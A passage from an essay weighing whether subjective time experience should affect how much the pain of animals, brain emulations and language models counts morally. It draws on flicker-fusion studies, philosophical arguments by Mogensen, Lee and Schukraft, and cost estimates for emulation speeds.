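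Merino-Rajme uses this to explain why an enjoyable party can feel short even though nothing at it seems to speed up. A guest may feel that the party has only just begun when she has been there for three hours. Yet her friends don't seem to talk faster than usual, and a dropped glass of wine seems to fall at its normal speed. On this theory, the guest has as many quanta as usual but notices fewer of them because the fun takes up her attention. During a boring film, people's attention wanders from the screen, so they notice more quanta than usual and the film seems to drag.

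Music is harder to explain because listening to it already requires us to experience time. In *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, Merino-Rajme proposes that an absorbing piece can seem to pass quickly because close attention breaks up felt time.

The party is a problem for the view that felt duration measures welfare. If only the quanta that people notice counted, a guest who was too happy to notice two-thirds of them would lose two-thirds of her pleasure. It seems much more likely that she enjoyed all three hours. Mogensen therefore considers a version of the theory that counts every moment, noticed or not. He suggests that people could still sense their moments coming faster because they would see details that normally blur, such as a fly's small changes of course.

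The distinction between having moments and noticing them also weakens an attractive argument that felt duration affects welfare. Some philosophers hold that an hour of pain is worse than an hour of equally intense pleasure is good. Mogensen notes that felt duration could explain this, because time tends to feel slower when people feel bad and faster when they feel good. An hour of pain would then last longer in the sense that matters for welfare. But if a painful hour feels longer only because the sufferer notices more of its moments, as with the boring film, it contains no additional pain.

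### Evidence for separate moments

Wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards. If a camera takes 24 pictures a second of a wheel with one painted spoke, and the wheel turns 23 times a second, each picture shows the spoke 1/24 of a turn short of where it was in the last one, so on the screen it creeps backwards. Mogensen cites experiments by Jan Schouten in 1967 and by Dale Purves and colleagues in 1996 in which people saw the same illusion when they looked directly at a spinning disc in steady light. Since no camera or flicker could have caused it, the likely explanation is that vision itself takes samples.

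Michael Herzog and colleagues reported more precise evidence in 2020. They showed people a stream of vertical lines, some with small offsets in opposite directions. Two opposite offsets cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other, so that people saw neither. The researchers then used three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. Only the first and second cancelled, although the third came just 160 milliseconds after the second. If the brain combined everything from the most recent 450 milliseconds in a continuously sliding window, the second and third should also have interacted. Mogensen takes this to mean that the brain had closed one window and started another.

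Other researchers link the moments to the alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical activity in the brain that repeats eight to twelve times a second. People with slower alpha rhythms are worse at telling apart two events in quick succession, perhaps because both fall into the same moment. Giovanna Mioni and colleagues used weak electrical currents to speed up or slow down participants' alpha rhythms, and found that this changed how long participants judged something to last.

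One cycle of the alpha rhythm takes about 83 to 125 milliseconds, roughly a quarter of Herzog's window or less, so the two can't both be the length of one basic moment. Mioni's experiment measured judged duration, which can change without changing how time feels. None of these results concerns pain. Mogensen notes that the psychologist Peter White reviewed the evidence for separate moments in 2018 and found it unpersuasive.

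A whole mind probably doesn't have a single rate, either. Lee discusses experiments by Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman on the "oddball" effect, in which an unusual item in a series of similar ones seems to last longer than the rest. When the oddball was a sound, a light flickering at the same time didn't appear to flicker any more slowly. If one stream of moments set the felt duration of everything, the flicker should have seemed to slow when the sound seemed to lengthen. Lee adds that hearing picks out much finer detail in time than sight does, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing.

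Kalish doubts that more moments would slow time down. If the number of moments per second doubled but a person's thoughts kept their old speed, a two-minute conversation would still fill two minutes of her thinking, so she would experience it in finer detail but not for longer. Similarly, a film shot and shown at 48 frames a second instead of 24 looks smoother but doesn't take longer to watch. On this view, extra moments go with slower time only if thought also speeds up, and the faster thought causes the slowing.

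### Counting painful moments

The most natural argument for giving fast minds more weight is that they have more subjective moments in each second. Jason Schukraft, who studied the question for Rethink Priorities, argued that an animal with more of these moments in a second goes through more pain in that second if the intensity is the same. He compared this to an electric shock, which can hurt one person more than another. What matters is how much the shock hurts, not how strong the current is. He saw no reason to measure intensity from the sufferer's point of view but duration by the clock.

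Mogensen (2024), in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, replies that the analogy supports counting how long a sensation lasts by the clock, not how long it seems to last. If someone touches a hot stove for half a second and feels the burn for an hour, he thinks we should count the hour, which a clock can measure. He compares counting seeming duration to ignoring how intense a pain is and asking how intense it seems, which may not even make sense.

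The reply deals with the analogy but not with the simpler thought behind it. If pain really comes in moments, and a bird has twice as many painful moments in a second as a human, it is natural to say that the bird has twice as much pain. Mogensen objects that moments can't be the basic unit, because a mind whose experience was truly continuous also seems possible. Such a mind could be in pain, and we would have to say how many painful moments it had. There seem to be three possible answers:

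- **No number.** Counting moments would then tell us nothing about how bad its pain was.
- **Infinitely many.** One second of its pain would contain more moments than a human lifetime of agony, and eight hours would contain no more than one second.
- **Exactly one for each unbroken stretch of consciousness.** Eight hours of pain would then be no worse than one second, provided that the mind was unconscious before and after.

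None of these is believable. A defender of moments could use them only for minds like ours and measure continuous minds in some other way. But then pain would no longer fundamentally consist of moments, and we would need a reason why dividing the same minute of pain into more of them makes it worse. Mogensen considers two possible reasons.

### Finer detail

A mind with more moments per second can usually perceive finer changes over time, and this might make some pains worse. Mogensen combines this with some philosophers' view that a pain twice as intense is more than twice as bad.

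Suppose badness is the square of intensity. A throbbing pain spends half its time at intensity 2 and half at intensity 10. For a mind that feels each throb separately, the average badness is (4 + 100) / 2 = 52. A slower mind might blur the throbs into a steady pain at their average intensity, 6, with a badness of 36. The first mind's pain would be about 44 percent worse, even though both pains last equally long by the clock.

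This argument relies on a guess about how blurred moments feel. If the slower mind felt each one at its peak intensity instead, it would have a steady pain of intensity 10 and a badness of 100, and would be worse off than the faster mind. Mogensen also points out that the argument doesn't apply to a steady ache, which feels the same at any level of detail. Even with a throbbing pain, once a mind's moments are short enough to catch every throb, shorter ones add nothing. So the argument couldn't justify multiplying a pain's badness by however many times faster a mind runs.

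### Gaps between moments

Mogensen also suggests that pain may not fill all the time we think it does. Perhaps experience comes in brief bursts separated by unconscious gaps that nobody notices. A mind with more bursts per second would then spend more of each second in pain, which would clearly be worse.

Gaps in experience are more plausible than they sound. An experience of a red, round patch is not itself red or round, so an experience of something unbroken needn't be unbroken either. But the experiments on vision don't show that there are gaps. Experience could change in steps without stopping between them, just as a liquid crystal screen holds each picture until it shows the next.

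If there are gaps, there is a limit to how much a faster rate can add. Suppose that a burst of pain normally lasts *x* milliseconds and the gap after it lasts *y* milliseconds. Pain then fills *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. The most that a faster rate can do is close the gaps, so that pain fills all of it, which multiplies the amount of pain by:

(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*

Nobody knows what *x* and *y* are. If bursts lasted 30 milliseconds and gaps 20, the limit would be 1 + 20/30, or about 1.67. The table shows how much pain different minds would have on those assumptions.

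| Mind | Bursts per second | Length of each burst | Pain per second | Compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 | 30 ms | 600 ms | 1 |
| Faster, with shorter gaps | 30 | 30 ms | 900 ms | 1.5 |
| Fast enough to close the gaps | 33.3 | 30 ms | 1,000 ms | 1.67 |
| A thousand times faster, with shorter bursts too | 20,000 | 0.03 ms | 600 ms | 1 |
| A thousand times slower, with longer gaps only | 0.02 | 30 ms | 0.6 ms | 0.001 |

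A faster rate could make pain a million times worse only if the gaps were about a million times as long as the bursts. With bursts of 30 milliseconds, a person would be unconscious for more than eight hours between bursts. Mogensen takes this as a reason to doubt that digital minds could suffer millions of times more than humans in an hour just by running millions of times faster.

A fast emulation might not gain anything. Mogensen says he knows of no reason to assume that bursts keep their length when they become more frequent. In an emulation that runs a thousand times faster in every respect, the bursts would presumably be a thousand times shorter, so pain would fill the same share of each second.

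The limit applies only to fast minds, whose weight could rise by at most two-thirds. If bursts kept their length and a slow mind had longer gaps between them, it would have far less pain per hour than a human. A very slow mind could have almost none, and so lose nearly all its weight.

On these figures, a person who treats an hour of a fast emulation's pain as equal to an hour of a human's underestimates the emulation's pain by at most 40 percent, far less than if experienced time were the right measure. The emulation's pain is worse because it fills more of the hour, so ignoring the gaps is also a mistake about clock time. As Mogensen acknowledges, his suggestion therefore doesn't show that felt duration matters at all.

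The limit disappears if the bursts take no time, a possibility Michael St. Jules raised in a comment on Mogensen's summary. If each moment of pain is instantaneous, their lengths always add up to zero, so we would have to count the moments instead. A mind with a thousand times as many moments of pain would then have a thousand times as much pain. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that he would need to think about more. St. Jules asked whether instantaneous moments were plausible, noting that a neuron doesn't fire in an instant. Kalish thinks they are unlikely, and adds that if sight, hearing and pain each came in instantaneous moments with no shared rhythm, they would almost never occur together. Counting would also bring back the problem with continuous minds, and St. Jules said he might give such minds infinitely more weight.

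In 2020, Schukraft thought there was about a 70 percent chance of morally relevant differences among animals in the rate of experience. Mogensen puts the chance at 10 to 30 percent, though he says his view isn't very stable. He is no more doubtful than Schukraft that the rates differ, but he is more doubtful that the differences matter morally.

### Whether there is a common unit

Any of these measures needs a unit that means the same thing in different minds. For the cognitive theory, that would be a unit of conscious thinking. Mogensen thinks we can perhaps compare humans without a precise unit, because their thinking is broadly alike. The less alike two minds are, the more comparing their amounts of thinking is like asking whether more electric charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

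Lee argues that information doesn't provide a unit for felt duration. Researchers could measure information by how unlikely a perceived scene was, how large a representation the brain needs for it, how fine its detail is, or how many events in it could help someone keep track of time. These measures can give different results. Closing our eyes cuts off a huge amount of information, but time doesn't seem to speed up. Lee also imagines a conscious creature with a rich flow of information and no internal clock. It would have plenty of experience without any feeling of how long things took. He concludes that the brain may use the flow of information to keep time, but that felt duration doesn't consist of that flow. He objects to Phillips on the same grounds, arguing that a great deal of thinking makes time feel slow only if something in the mind uses the thinking to measure time.

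Lee's doubt that a stretch of experience has a felt length of its own also affects comparisons between minds. He imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly, who perceive the world normally but at different rates. Slowly experiences a one-second sound the way Quickly experiences a two-second sound. Both are then in equally intense pain for five minutes. Most people would want to say that Slowly suffers more, but the two pains match at every moment, and Lee can't find anything in them that could be the extra suffering.

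Lee bases this on his view that when someone hears one note follow another, a single experience presents both notes and their order. He thinks a longer stretch of consciousness is only a series of such experiences. Other philosophers think that experience is itself a process, with the first note in one part and the second in another. Their view leaves more room for a felt length, and Lee accepts that his conclusion depends on rejecting it.

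Lee thinks all that remains is how long an experience seems, in retrospect, to have lasted. This is a poor measure of welfare. Nobody facing an operation without anaesthetic would be much comforted to hear that it would seem short afterwards. The impression can also change from one minute to the next, and some pains are so disorienting that they leave no impression of their length. Lee admits that these consequences are hard to accept, but thinks there is less evidence for the alternative.

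Moments of experience, or quanta, look more promising as a unit. Merino-Rajme argues that people can compare the felt durations of a handclap and a concert because the quantum is the unit for both. Mogensen compares the quantum to the metal bar that once defined the metre. But each mind has its own standard. A bee's quantum and a human's each count as one unit by definition, which doesn't show that a painful quantum contains as much pain in the bee as in the human.

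The problem is much smaller when we compare an emulation with the person whose brain it copies. Every thought and moment in one has a counterpart in the other, so we can compare their rates without first agreeing on a unit. If the emulation runs a thousand times faster, it has a thousand times as many thoughts in an hour, and a thousand times as many moments. Someone who won't multiply a bee's pain by any particular number can reasonably say that nobody knows how to calculate the number. They couldn't say this about the emulation, so they would have to argue that running a thousand times faster makes no difference to how much its pain counts.

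## Evidence on how fast other animals experience time

In 2020, Schukraft made a rough estimate that honeybees and songbirds have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per minute of clock time as humans do. Animals are the only existing minds whose native timescales might differ much from ours, so we can check whether such differences are real only by studying animals.

Other animals can't tell us how fast time seems to pass for them, so Schukraft relied on indirect measures. He considered thirteen, covering how fast signals travel through the nervous system, how quickly an animal acts and how finely its senses divide up time. No formula converts these into a rate of experience, so his estimate is a judgment. He based it on songbirds and honeybees coming out fast on several measures, and he trusts that agreement more than any single measure.

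### Flickering lights

Researchers have the most data on critical flicker-fusion frequency (CFF), the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady to an animal. Some studies train animals to tell flickering light from steady light. Chickens, for example, learned to choose between a flickering window and a steady one for food, and researchers varied the flicker rate to find where the birds could no longer tell the two apart. Other studies record the eye's electrical response to a flashing light. The training method often gives lower figures, since an eye can respond to flicker that the animal doesn't notice.

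Humans have a CFF of about 60 flashes a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). The pied flycatcher, a small insect-eating bird, reaches 146 Hz, and honeybees reach about 200 Hz. *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, a 2022 systematic review, reports extremes of 0.57 Hz for a giant land snail and 300 to 500 Hz for a beetle. The beetle's figure is doubtful because the researchers who measured it said it wasn't accurate, and because it came from a pit organ, which senses heat, rather than an eye.

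Close relatives can differ more than distant ones. Trout have a CFF of about 27 Hz and salmon 72, while hermit crabs, humans and goldfish all fall between 53 and 67. An animal's way of life seems to explain much of this. *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013) compared vertebrates, allowing for the light each species lives in, and found that small animals and those with fast metabolisms tended to have higher CFFs. Fast vision uses a lot of energy, and it is more useful to an animal with a small, quick body.

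The link is loose, however. *Temporal vision* (2021), a review, finds only "some support" for it in the 34 species that Healy and colleagues analysed, and criticises many CFF studies for not properly recording the light level or the temperature. In *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016), Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues used the 2013 results to predict a threshold of 95 Hz for the pied flycatcher, based on its weight and metabolism. The measured threshold was about 50% higher.

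Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026) describes a larger comparison, published that year, of 237 species. It found that flying animals have thresholds roughly twice as high as those that don't fly. Predators that chase fast prey have higher thresholds than animals whose food moves slowly or not at all. Animals active in bright light generally have faster vision than those that live in the dark. In water, smaller and more agile species tend to see faster than large ones.

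The university's announcement also says that animals "experience time itself at dramatically different speeds", which tests with a flickering light can't show. Andrew Jackson, one of Healy's co-authors on the 2013 study, was more careful in Gizmodo's *How do animals perceive time*, saying he was interested less in the passage of time than in how fast animals perceive and react to events.

### Reactions and birdsong

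Small animals also tend to react faster than large ones. Heather More and Maxwell Donelan found in 2018 that the smallest land mammals react about 17 times faster than the largest. Much of the difference comes from body size, because a nerve signal travels metres in an elephant's leg and only centimetres in a shrew's. Small animals also move faster, so the reaction delay in the largest mammals, as a share of the time a movement takes, is only about double that in the smallest.

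Many fast reactions don't involve experience. Some flies startle within 5 milliseconds, but people also pull back from a hot stove before they feel pain. Choices are better evidence than reflexes. Rats can recognise a new smell and begin to respond within 140 milliseconds, although it's hard to know how much of that is conscious.

Schukraft suggests testing animals for the "attentional blink", a brief lapse in attention. When people watch for two targets in a rapid series of images, they often miss the second if it appears about 300 milliseconds after the first. They usually catch it if the gap is only 100 milliseconds, or if it is longer than 700. If trained birds had the same lapse but recovered three times as fast, that would be evidence about the speed of their attention, not only of their eyes or muscles.

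Birdsong looks more like conscious behaviour than a startle reflex does. Zebra finch calls contain patterns that repeat every 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, too fast for most people to pick out. The songbirds that researchers have tested can generally hear timing details three to five times finer than humans can. Robert Dooling and Bernard Lohr reviewed the evidence in 2006 and suggested that the birds' hearing might in effect be "stretching" time.

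Schukraft suggests that finches may just be good at processing finch calls. Someone learning a language loses track of rapid speech that a native speaker follows easily, but nobody thinks time passes more slowly for the native speaker. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because practice helps a language learner but wouldn't let a human hear what a finch hears. Lee's comparison of human hearing and sight also suggests that finer hearing needn't make time seem slower.

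These measures roughly explain the range of "2 to 10 times". The flycatcher's flicker threshold is 2.4 times ours, the honeybee's is 3.3 times ours, and songbird hearing is three to five times as fine as ours. Honeybees can also separate two smells that arrive 6 milliseconds apart, and both bees and songbirds have tightly packed neurons, which shortens the distance signals travel. Schukraft thinks ten times the human rate is the most that is likely for any animal. He expects the fastest rate of experience to be at most 100 times the slowest, with humans near the middle.

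### From the eye to the mind

All of this assumes that animals with faster senses also have faster experiences. Schukraft's companion study for Rethink Priorities, *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, examines that assumption for flicker.

The argument for treating fast vision as a sign of fast experience is that fast vision takes energy, so natural selection should favour it only in animals that can act on the extra detail. If acting on it takes conscious decisions, fast eyes would be of little use without a fast mind. A ground squirrel that spots a predator has to judge whether the predator has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow, and which alarm call to give. Its flicker-fusion threshold of 120 Hz may therefore be a sign of fast experience. The tsetse fly has a higher threshold, 145 Hz, but it probably behaves more rigidly and would gain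 little from extra time to think, so its threshold is weaker evidence of fast experience.

There is also some evidence from humans. The shortest gap at which people can tell which of two events came first is about the same for sight, hearing and touch, so the pace of perception may not be specific to one sense. In 2012, Nobuhiro Hagura and colleagues found that just before people reached for something, a flickering light seemed to flicker more slowly and they got better at detecting briefly flashed letters. In that case, a change in how long things seemed to last did go with faster vision.

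The simplest objection is that a person's threshold falls in a dim room, but time doesn't seem to speed up there. A fly becomes harder to follow by eye, but its buzz keeps the same pitch. Schukraft replies that only an animal's highest threshold, measured in the best conditions, could be evidence of how it experiences time. But the volunteers who fell into a net showed no improvement in vision, even though their falls seemed long afterwards.

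The fastest flicker an eye can follow sometimes varies within a single animal. *Spectral sensitivity and temporal resolution of the sexually dimorphic compound eyes* (2025) reports that males of one mayfly species have two-part eyes, in which the upper part follows flicker up to about 149 Hz and the lower part up to about 104 Hz. *Photoreceptor physiology of two species of crab spiders* (2026) found that in one species, one pair of eyes follows flicker up to just over 10 Hz and another up to about 25 Hz. If the eye set the pace of experience, the spider would experience time at two speeds at once, one about two and a half times as fast as the other. It's much more plausible that the eyes do different jobs.

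Results for lizards can depend heavily on the method. *The Visual Ecology of Anolis Lizards* (2026) describes electrical recordings from three species that live in deep shade, partial shade and full sun. Their eyes had nearly the same thresholds. But *Temporal vision* reports that when other researchers watched seven species follow a turning striped drum, the species that preferred brighter places had clearly higher thresholds.

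Ishan Singhal, Jonathan Birch and Anil Seth, whose paper LSE's *New paper explores how animals experience time* (2026) announced in June, reject flicker as a measure of experience. According to The Debrief's *Scientists Say ‘Timescapes’ Could Unlock the Mystery Behind Non-Human Perception of Time*, they argue that it captures only the sensitivity of the retina. This seems too strong for the experiments with trained animals, which have to act on what they see. But their proposal doesn't depend on it. They want to measure five things separately:

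- how the brain assembles a single moment from its inputs
- how it revises that moment as new information arrives
- how long attention stays on one thing
- how long a perception lasts after its cause has gone
- how long a perception stays stable before it switches to another

One species can perform very differently across these tasks. If an animal updates what it sees quickly but shifts its attention slowly, there is no single speed-up factor by which to multiply its pain. This is a problem for Schukraft's estimate that better measurements wouldn't solve.

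Precision is also different from speed. *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception* (2026) measured the alpha rhythm, flicker threshold and duration judgments of the same people. Sensitivity here means the ability to tell similar durations apart. A watch that shows hundredths of a second is more sensitive than one that shows only minutes, but it doesn't run any faster.

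Schukraft himself put the chance that flicker roughly tracks subjective time at about 40 percent, and he showed how he got there. He thought it 45 percent likely that humans sometimes go through real changes in how fast they experience time. If they do, he thought it 90 percent likely that species differ too, and if they don't, 55 percent. The chance that species differ is then:

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.71

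If species do differ, he gave flicker a 55 percent chance of tracking the difference. Multiplying that by the 71 percent chance that they differ gives about 39 percent. This estimate applies only to animals that live in bright places, rely heavily on sight and behave flexibly. The inputs are one researcher's guesses, made before the results on mayflies and spiders and the "timescapes" paper, all of which seem to be reasons to lower the estimate.

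### An hour of a flycatcher's pain

If flicker thresholds did give true speed-up factors, the flycatcher's factor would be about 2.4, because its threshold is 146 Hz and the human threshold is about 60 Hz. An hour of pain for the bird would then count as about 2.4 hours of equally intense pain for a human.

| Animal | CFF | An hour of pain would count as |
|---|---|---|
| Giant land snail | 0.57 Hz | 34 seconds |
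| Leatherback turtle | 15 Hz | 15 minutes |
| Cuttlefish | 42 Hz | 42 minutes |
| Human | 60 Hz | 1 hour |
| Dog | 80 Hz | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 Hz | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| Honeybee | 200 Hz | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Even on this assumption, the estimate is less precise than it looks. *Critical flicker fusion frequency* (2025), a review of what distorts the measure, reports human ranges of 10 to 60 Hz in one source and 50 to 90 Hz in another, and gives 35 to 40 Hz as typical for normal adults. The flycatcher's hour would count as 4.2 hours if the human figure were 35 Hz, and as 1.6 hours if it were 90 Hz. Schukraft also warns that the rate of experience may not be proportional to the threshold.

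If the threshold reflects only the eye, the right-hand column has no basis. The flycatcher's hour would then count as one hour, unless other evidence showed that its experience was fast. The bird would see a fly's path in more detail than we do, as a person with good eyesight sees more leaves on a tree.

Someone who is unsure could take a weighted average. With a 39 percent chance that the factor is 2.43 and a 61 percent chance that it is 1, the flycatcher's hour would count as 0.39 × 2.43 + 0.61 × 1, or about 1.6 hours. But this treats "roughly tracks" as if it meant "gives the exact factor", and it assumes that subjective time is the right measure of pain. Anyone who shares Mogensen's doubts about the second assumption should arrive at a figure closer to one hour.

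### Counting speed twice

An estimate can easily give a fast animal too much weight by counting its speed twice. Suppose a flycatcher is in pain at intensity 5 for an hour. By the clock, its total pain is 5. If its experience runs 2.43 times as fast as ours and subjective time is what counts, the total is about 12. Someone might then reason that fast animals have richer lives, and so a higher moral status, and multiply by 2.43 again. The total would then be nearly 30, almost six times the clock figure, although the bird has only 2.43 times as much pain.

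Schukraft agrees that the second multiplication is a mistake. Having more welfare doesn't make each unit of it worth more. A fast bird in pain is no worse off at any single instant than a slow bird in equally intense pain, and its speed matters only as time passes.

He does think that speed affects an animal's capacity for welfare over a lifetime, or how much good or bad its life can contain. If two species live equally long by the clock and one experiences time faster, more is at stake in improving that species' lives. Adjusting for speed in this way is harmless as long as people do it only once. A charity that has already given a year of bird life more weight because birds experience time quickly shouldn't also count each hour of their pain as 2.4 hours.

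### Calendar years and flickering lamps

Suppose a flycatcher lives for two years and a leatherback turtle for fifty. The turtle lives 25 times as long by the calendar. If flicker measurements gave the true rates of experience, the bird would have nearly five subjective years and the turtle twelve and a half, or only about 2.6 times as many. Mogensen's suggestion that people underestimate the lifetime welfare of whole classes of animals would then be right, at least for small birds.

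Measuring these lives in calendar years would be chronism if the animals experienced time at different rates, the difference mattered morally, and people ignored it without a good reason. Schukraft put the probability of substantial differences at only about 70 percent, meaning that some animals spend at least half their waking lives experiencing time at least twice as fast as others. Whether such differences matter morally is a separate dispute. People who use calendar years because there is no reliable alternative have a good reason, so the practice isn't chronism on present evidence.

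That reason is less convincing from someone who ranks animals by neuron count. Neuron counts are also an uncertain guide to welfare, but, as Rethink Priorities points out, they give a very different ranking. Honeybees have only about a million neurons, so they rank low by neuron count, but they rank near the top by flicker. Humans rank very high by neuron count and only in the middle by flicker. People who demand proof that flicker tracks welfare, but don't ask the same of the measure that favours humans, may well be biased, especially since experiments suggest that we see less mind in things that move much faster or slower than we do.

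Artificial lighting is a clearer case. Older fluorescent lamps flicker at rates that look steady to us but that many animals can see. *The Effects of Light on Vertebrate Welfare* (2025) warns that this flicker may cause discomfort or stress in aquariums, zoos and farms, and may interfere with how animals find food and interact. Modern LED drivers can avoid the problem by running above 1,000 Hz. Any harm would come from seeing the flicker, whether or not flicker thresholds are evidence about subjective time. A farmer who has never heard of the problem is only ignorant, but one who knows that the lamps distress the hens, could easily replace them, and doesn't bother because they look fine to people would be treating the hens badly because their timescale differs from a human's.

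### What the figures mean for slow animals

About two-thirds of the animals studied have lower flicker thresholds than humans. Using the ratios as speed-up factors would therefore reduce the weight given to an hour of pain for most species, in some cases drastically. An hour for the giant snail would count as 34 seconds. But Schukraft doubts that any animal experiences time more than ten times more slowly than we do, so by his reckoning the snail's hour should count as at least six minutes.

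Body temperature also affects the threshold. If a lizard's threshold at a given moment set its rate of experience, an injury might count for less on a cold morning than on a warm afternoon. Using the highest threshold for each species avoids this result but assumes that chilling a lizard doesn't slow its experience at all, which nobody has shown.

A low flicker threshold is also weaker evidence about the pace of experience than a high one. Fast vision uses a lot of energy, so an animal that has it presumably needs it for something. Slow vision may mean only that the animal lives in dim light, where an eye has to collect light for longer, or that it relies on another sense. Bats find their way largely by hearing and guinea pigs rely on smell, and Schukraft doesn't think their modest flicker thresholds show that they experience time slowly. Leatherback turtles often dive into deep, dark water,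 where slow eyes would suit them whatever the pace of their experience. A vet who gave a turtle's pain a quarter of the usual weight because of its flicker threshold might be discounting that pain only because the turtle's eyes are adapted to the dark.

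## What the timescale of a digital mind would be

Schukraft doubted that any animal experiences time more than ten times faster or slower than humans do. An emulation could differ from us by far more, and its speed would be much easier to measure because we could compare it directly with the brain it copies. An emulation with a speed-up factor of 1,000 does the same processing as that brain in a thousandth of the clock time. We can't infer from this whether it has any experiences, or whether they would speed up too.

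### How fast the hardware could run

Neurons seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second. A modern processor ticks about three billion times a second, which is ten million times faster than a neuron firing 300 times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while optical fibre carries them at about 200 million metres a second, 1.7 million times faster. People who imagine minds running a million times faster than ours usually rely on comparisons like these. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) says only that processing in chips can be orders of magnitude faster than in brains.

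These ratios compare parts rather than whole minds. A processor needs many operations to work out what a single neuron will do next, and an emulation has to advance the whole brain in small steps. Suppose an accurate emulation takes 10,000 steps for each second of brain activity. At three billion ticks a second, hardware that could update the entire brain in a single tick would run the emulation only 300,000 times faster than a biological brain. A real update would take many ticks, so a factor of a million probably requires something other than today's processors.

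Total computing power also limits how fast a digital mind could run. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a forecast for Rethink Priorities, adopts Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would match what a human brain does. A faithful copy of one particular brain might need far more. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, can perform at most 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so by Carlsmith's estimate one chip could in theory run an emulation at 4.5 times human speed. Reaching a million times human speed would take about 222,000 of these chips, drawing about 222 megawatts.

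The chips would also have to be very close together. A signal that takes ten milliseconds to travel between two regions of a human brain would have to arrive within ten nanoseconds, and light travels only three metres in that time. Nobody could fit 222,000 of today's chips into so small a space. A thousandfold speedup looks much more manageable, because it would take about 220 chips and the same signal could travel up to three kilometres.

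### What speed would cost

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that cost would largely decide how slowly emulations run. His reasoning appears in a blog post by Grace (2015), *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. The main costs of running an emulation are computing and memory. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, but about the same amount of memory to store the contents of her brain. So, roughly:

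cost per clock hour = (computing cost at human speed × speed-up factor) + memory cost

When computing makes up most of an emulation's cost, halving the emulation's speed nearly halves that cost. When computing and memory cost the same, halving the speed saves only a quarter of the total, and halving it again saves a sixth of what is left. Hanson therefore expects the slowest emulations to run at about the speed where the two costs are equal.

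The prices of computing and memory had been falling at similar rates, so Hanson used their 2015 ratio as a rough guide to the future. The table gives his range of speeds for the slowest emulations and what those speeds would mean.

| Speed compared with a human | Clock time for one second of experience | Experience since the beginning of the universe |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 12 days | 14,000 years |
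| One ten-billionth (middle estimate) | 317 years | 1.4 years |
| One hundred-trillionth | 3.2 million years | 1.2 hours |

The highest estimate is a hundred million times the lowest, so the figures are only a rough guide. They would also change with relative prices, since the two costs would balance at a higher speed if computing became cheaper relative to memory. But even at the middle estimate, an emulation would experience a thousand clock years as about three seconds, and Grace says that immortality at such speeds "looks a lot like dying".

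We can infer much less from cost about how fast a typical emulation would run. On Hanson's middle estimate, memory accounts for only about a ten-billionth of the cost of an emulation at human speed. A company could therefore get the same amount of work, at almost the same cost, from 320 emulations at human speed or 20 at sixteen times that speed.

The speed would then depend on other things. Finishing a job early is often worth little, and a mind operating a human-sized robot at a thousand times human speed would spend most of its time waiting for its hands to move. Faster minds would also have to be closer together to converse. If two speakers can tolerate a tenth of a second of experienced delay, they can talk over optical fibre from 10,000 kilometres apart at human speed, but they would have to be within ten kilometres at a thousand times human speed and within ten metres at a million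 times.

An emulation's speed would therefore be more like a setting than a trait. Its owner could slow it down when electricity is expensive or speed it up before a deadline. A finch has a native timescale, if animals differ in this way at all, but an emulation whose speed changes every week may not have one. Slow emulations would often be those nobody was willing to pay much to run, so it could be hard to tell whether people looked down on them for being slow or for being poor.

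### Why language models are harder to time

A language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, isn't a copy of any particular brain, so there is no original to compare it with. The hardware processes the user's message more or less all at once, then produces the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, adding each token to the input for the next. When the reply is complete, computation for that conversation stops. If the user comes back a week later, a different machine can continue the conversation from the saved text.

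While a cluster of chips computes one reply, it often interweaves that work with the computations for many others, as Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*. Shiller thinks that even if the computation for one reply would produce consciousness when run by itself, it is unclear what we should say when a cluster runs it in between pieces of other replies.

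Nobody knows whether language models have experiences. *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft by Schwitzgebel, treats it as possible both that AI systems will be as richly conscious as humans within thirty years and that their apparent humanity is empty mimicry. This uncertainty is easy to confuse with uncertainty about speed, because a one-in-ten chance that a system is in pain for ten seconds may deserve as much concern as one second of pain that is certain. But if we later find that the system is conscious, it will have been in pain for ten seconds, whereas a system we know to be conscious but slow would still have only one second of pain.

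### One exchange on several clocks

If a language model has experiences, we could time them by counting computing steps, tokens or conversations, or by using an ordinary clock. Here is an example with invented figures. A user asks for help with a letter, and the model produces 400 tokens in eight seconds. The user spends five minutes reading them, then asks for a shorter version, and the model produces another 100 tokens in two seconds. The model has 70 billion parameters (numbers set during training) arranged in 80 layers that run one after another.

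| Clock | What it counts | Length of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Wall time, from first token to last | Everything, including the user's reading time | 5 minutes 10 seconds |
| Wall time while producing text | The two replies | 10 seconds |
| Tokens, at 100 per second | 500 tokens | 5 seconds |
| Tokens, at the speed of human speech | 500 tokens | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| Arithmetic, at the brain's estimated rate | 70 trillion operations | 0.07 seconds |
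| Steps in a row, at 100 per second | 500 tokens × 80 layers = 40,000 steps | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Conversations | One | No length |

The rate of 100 tokens a second comes from Shiller, who uses it to estimate how many digital minds there could be. The arithmetic figure uses Shiller's rule of two operations per parameter for each token. The speech rate assumes 150 words a minute and four tokens for every three words. The figure of 100 steps a second is a rough guess at how many neurons can fire one after another in a second.

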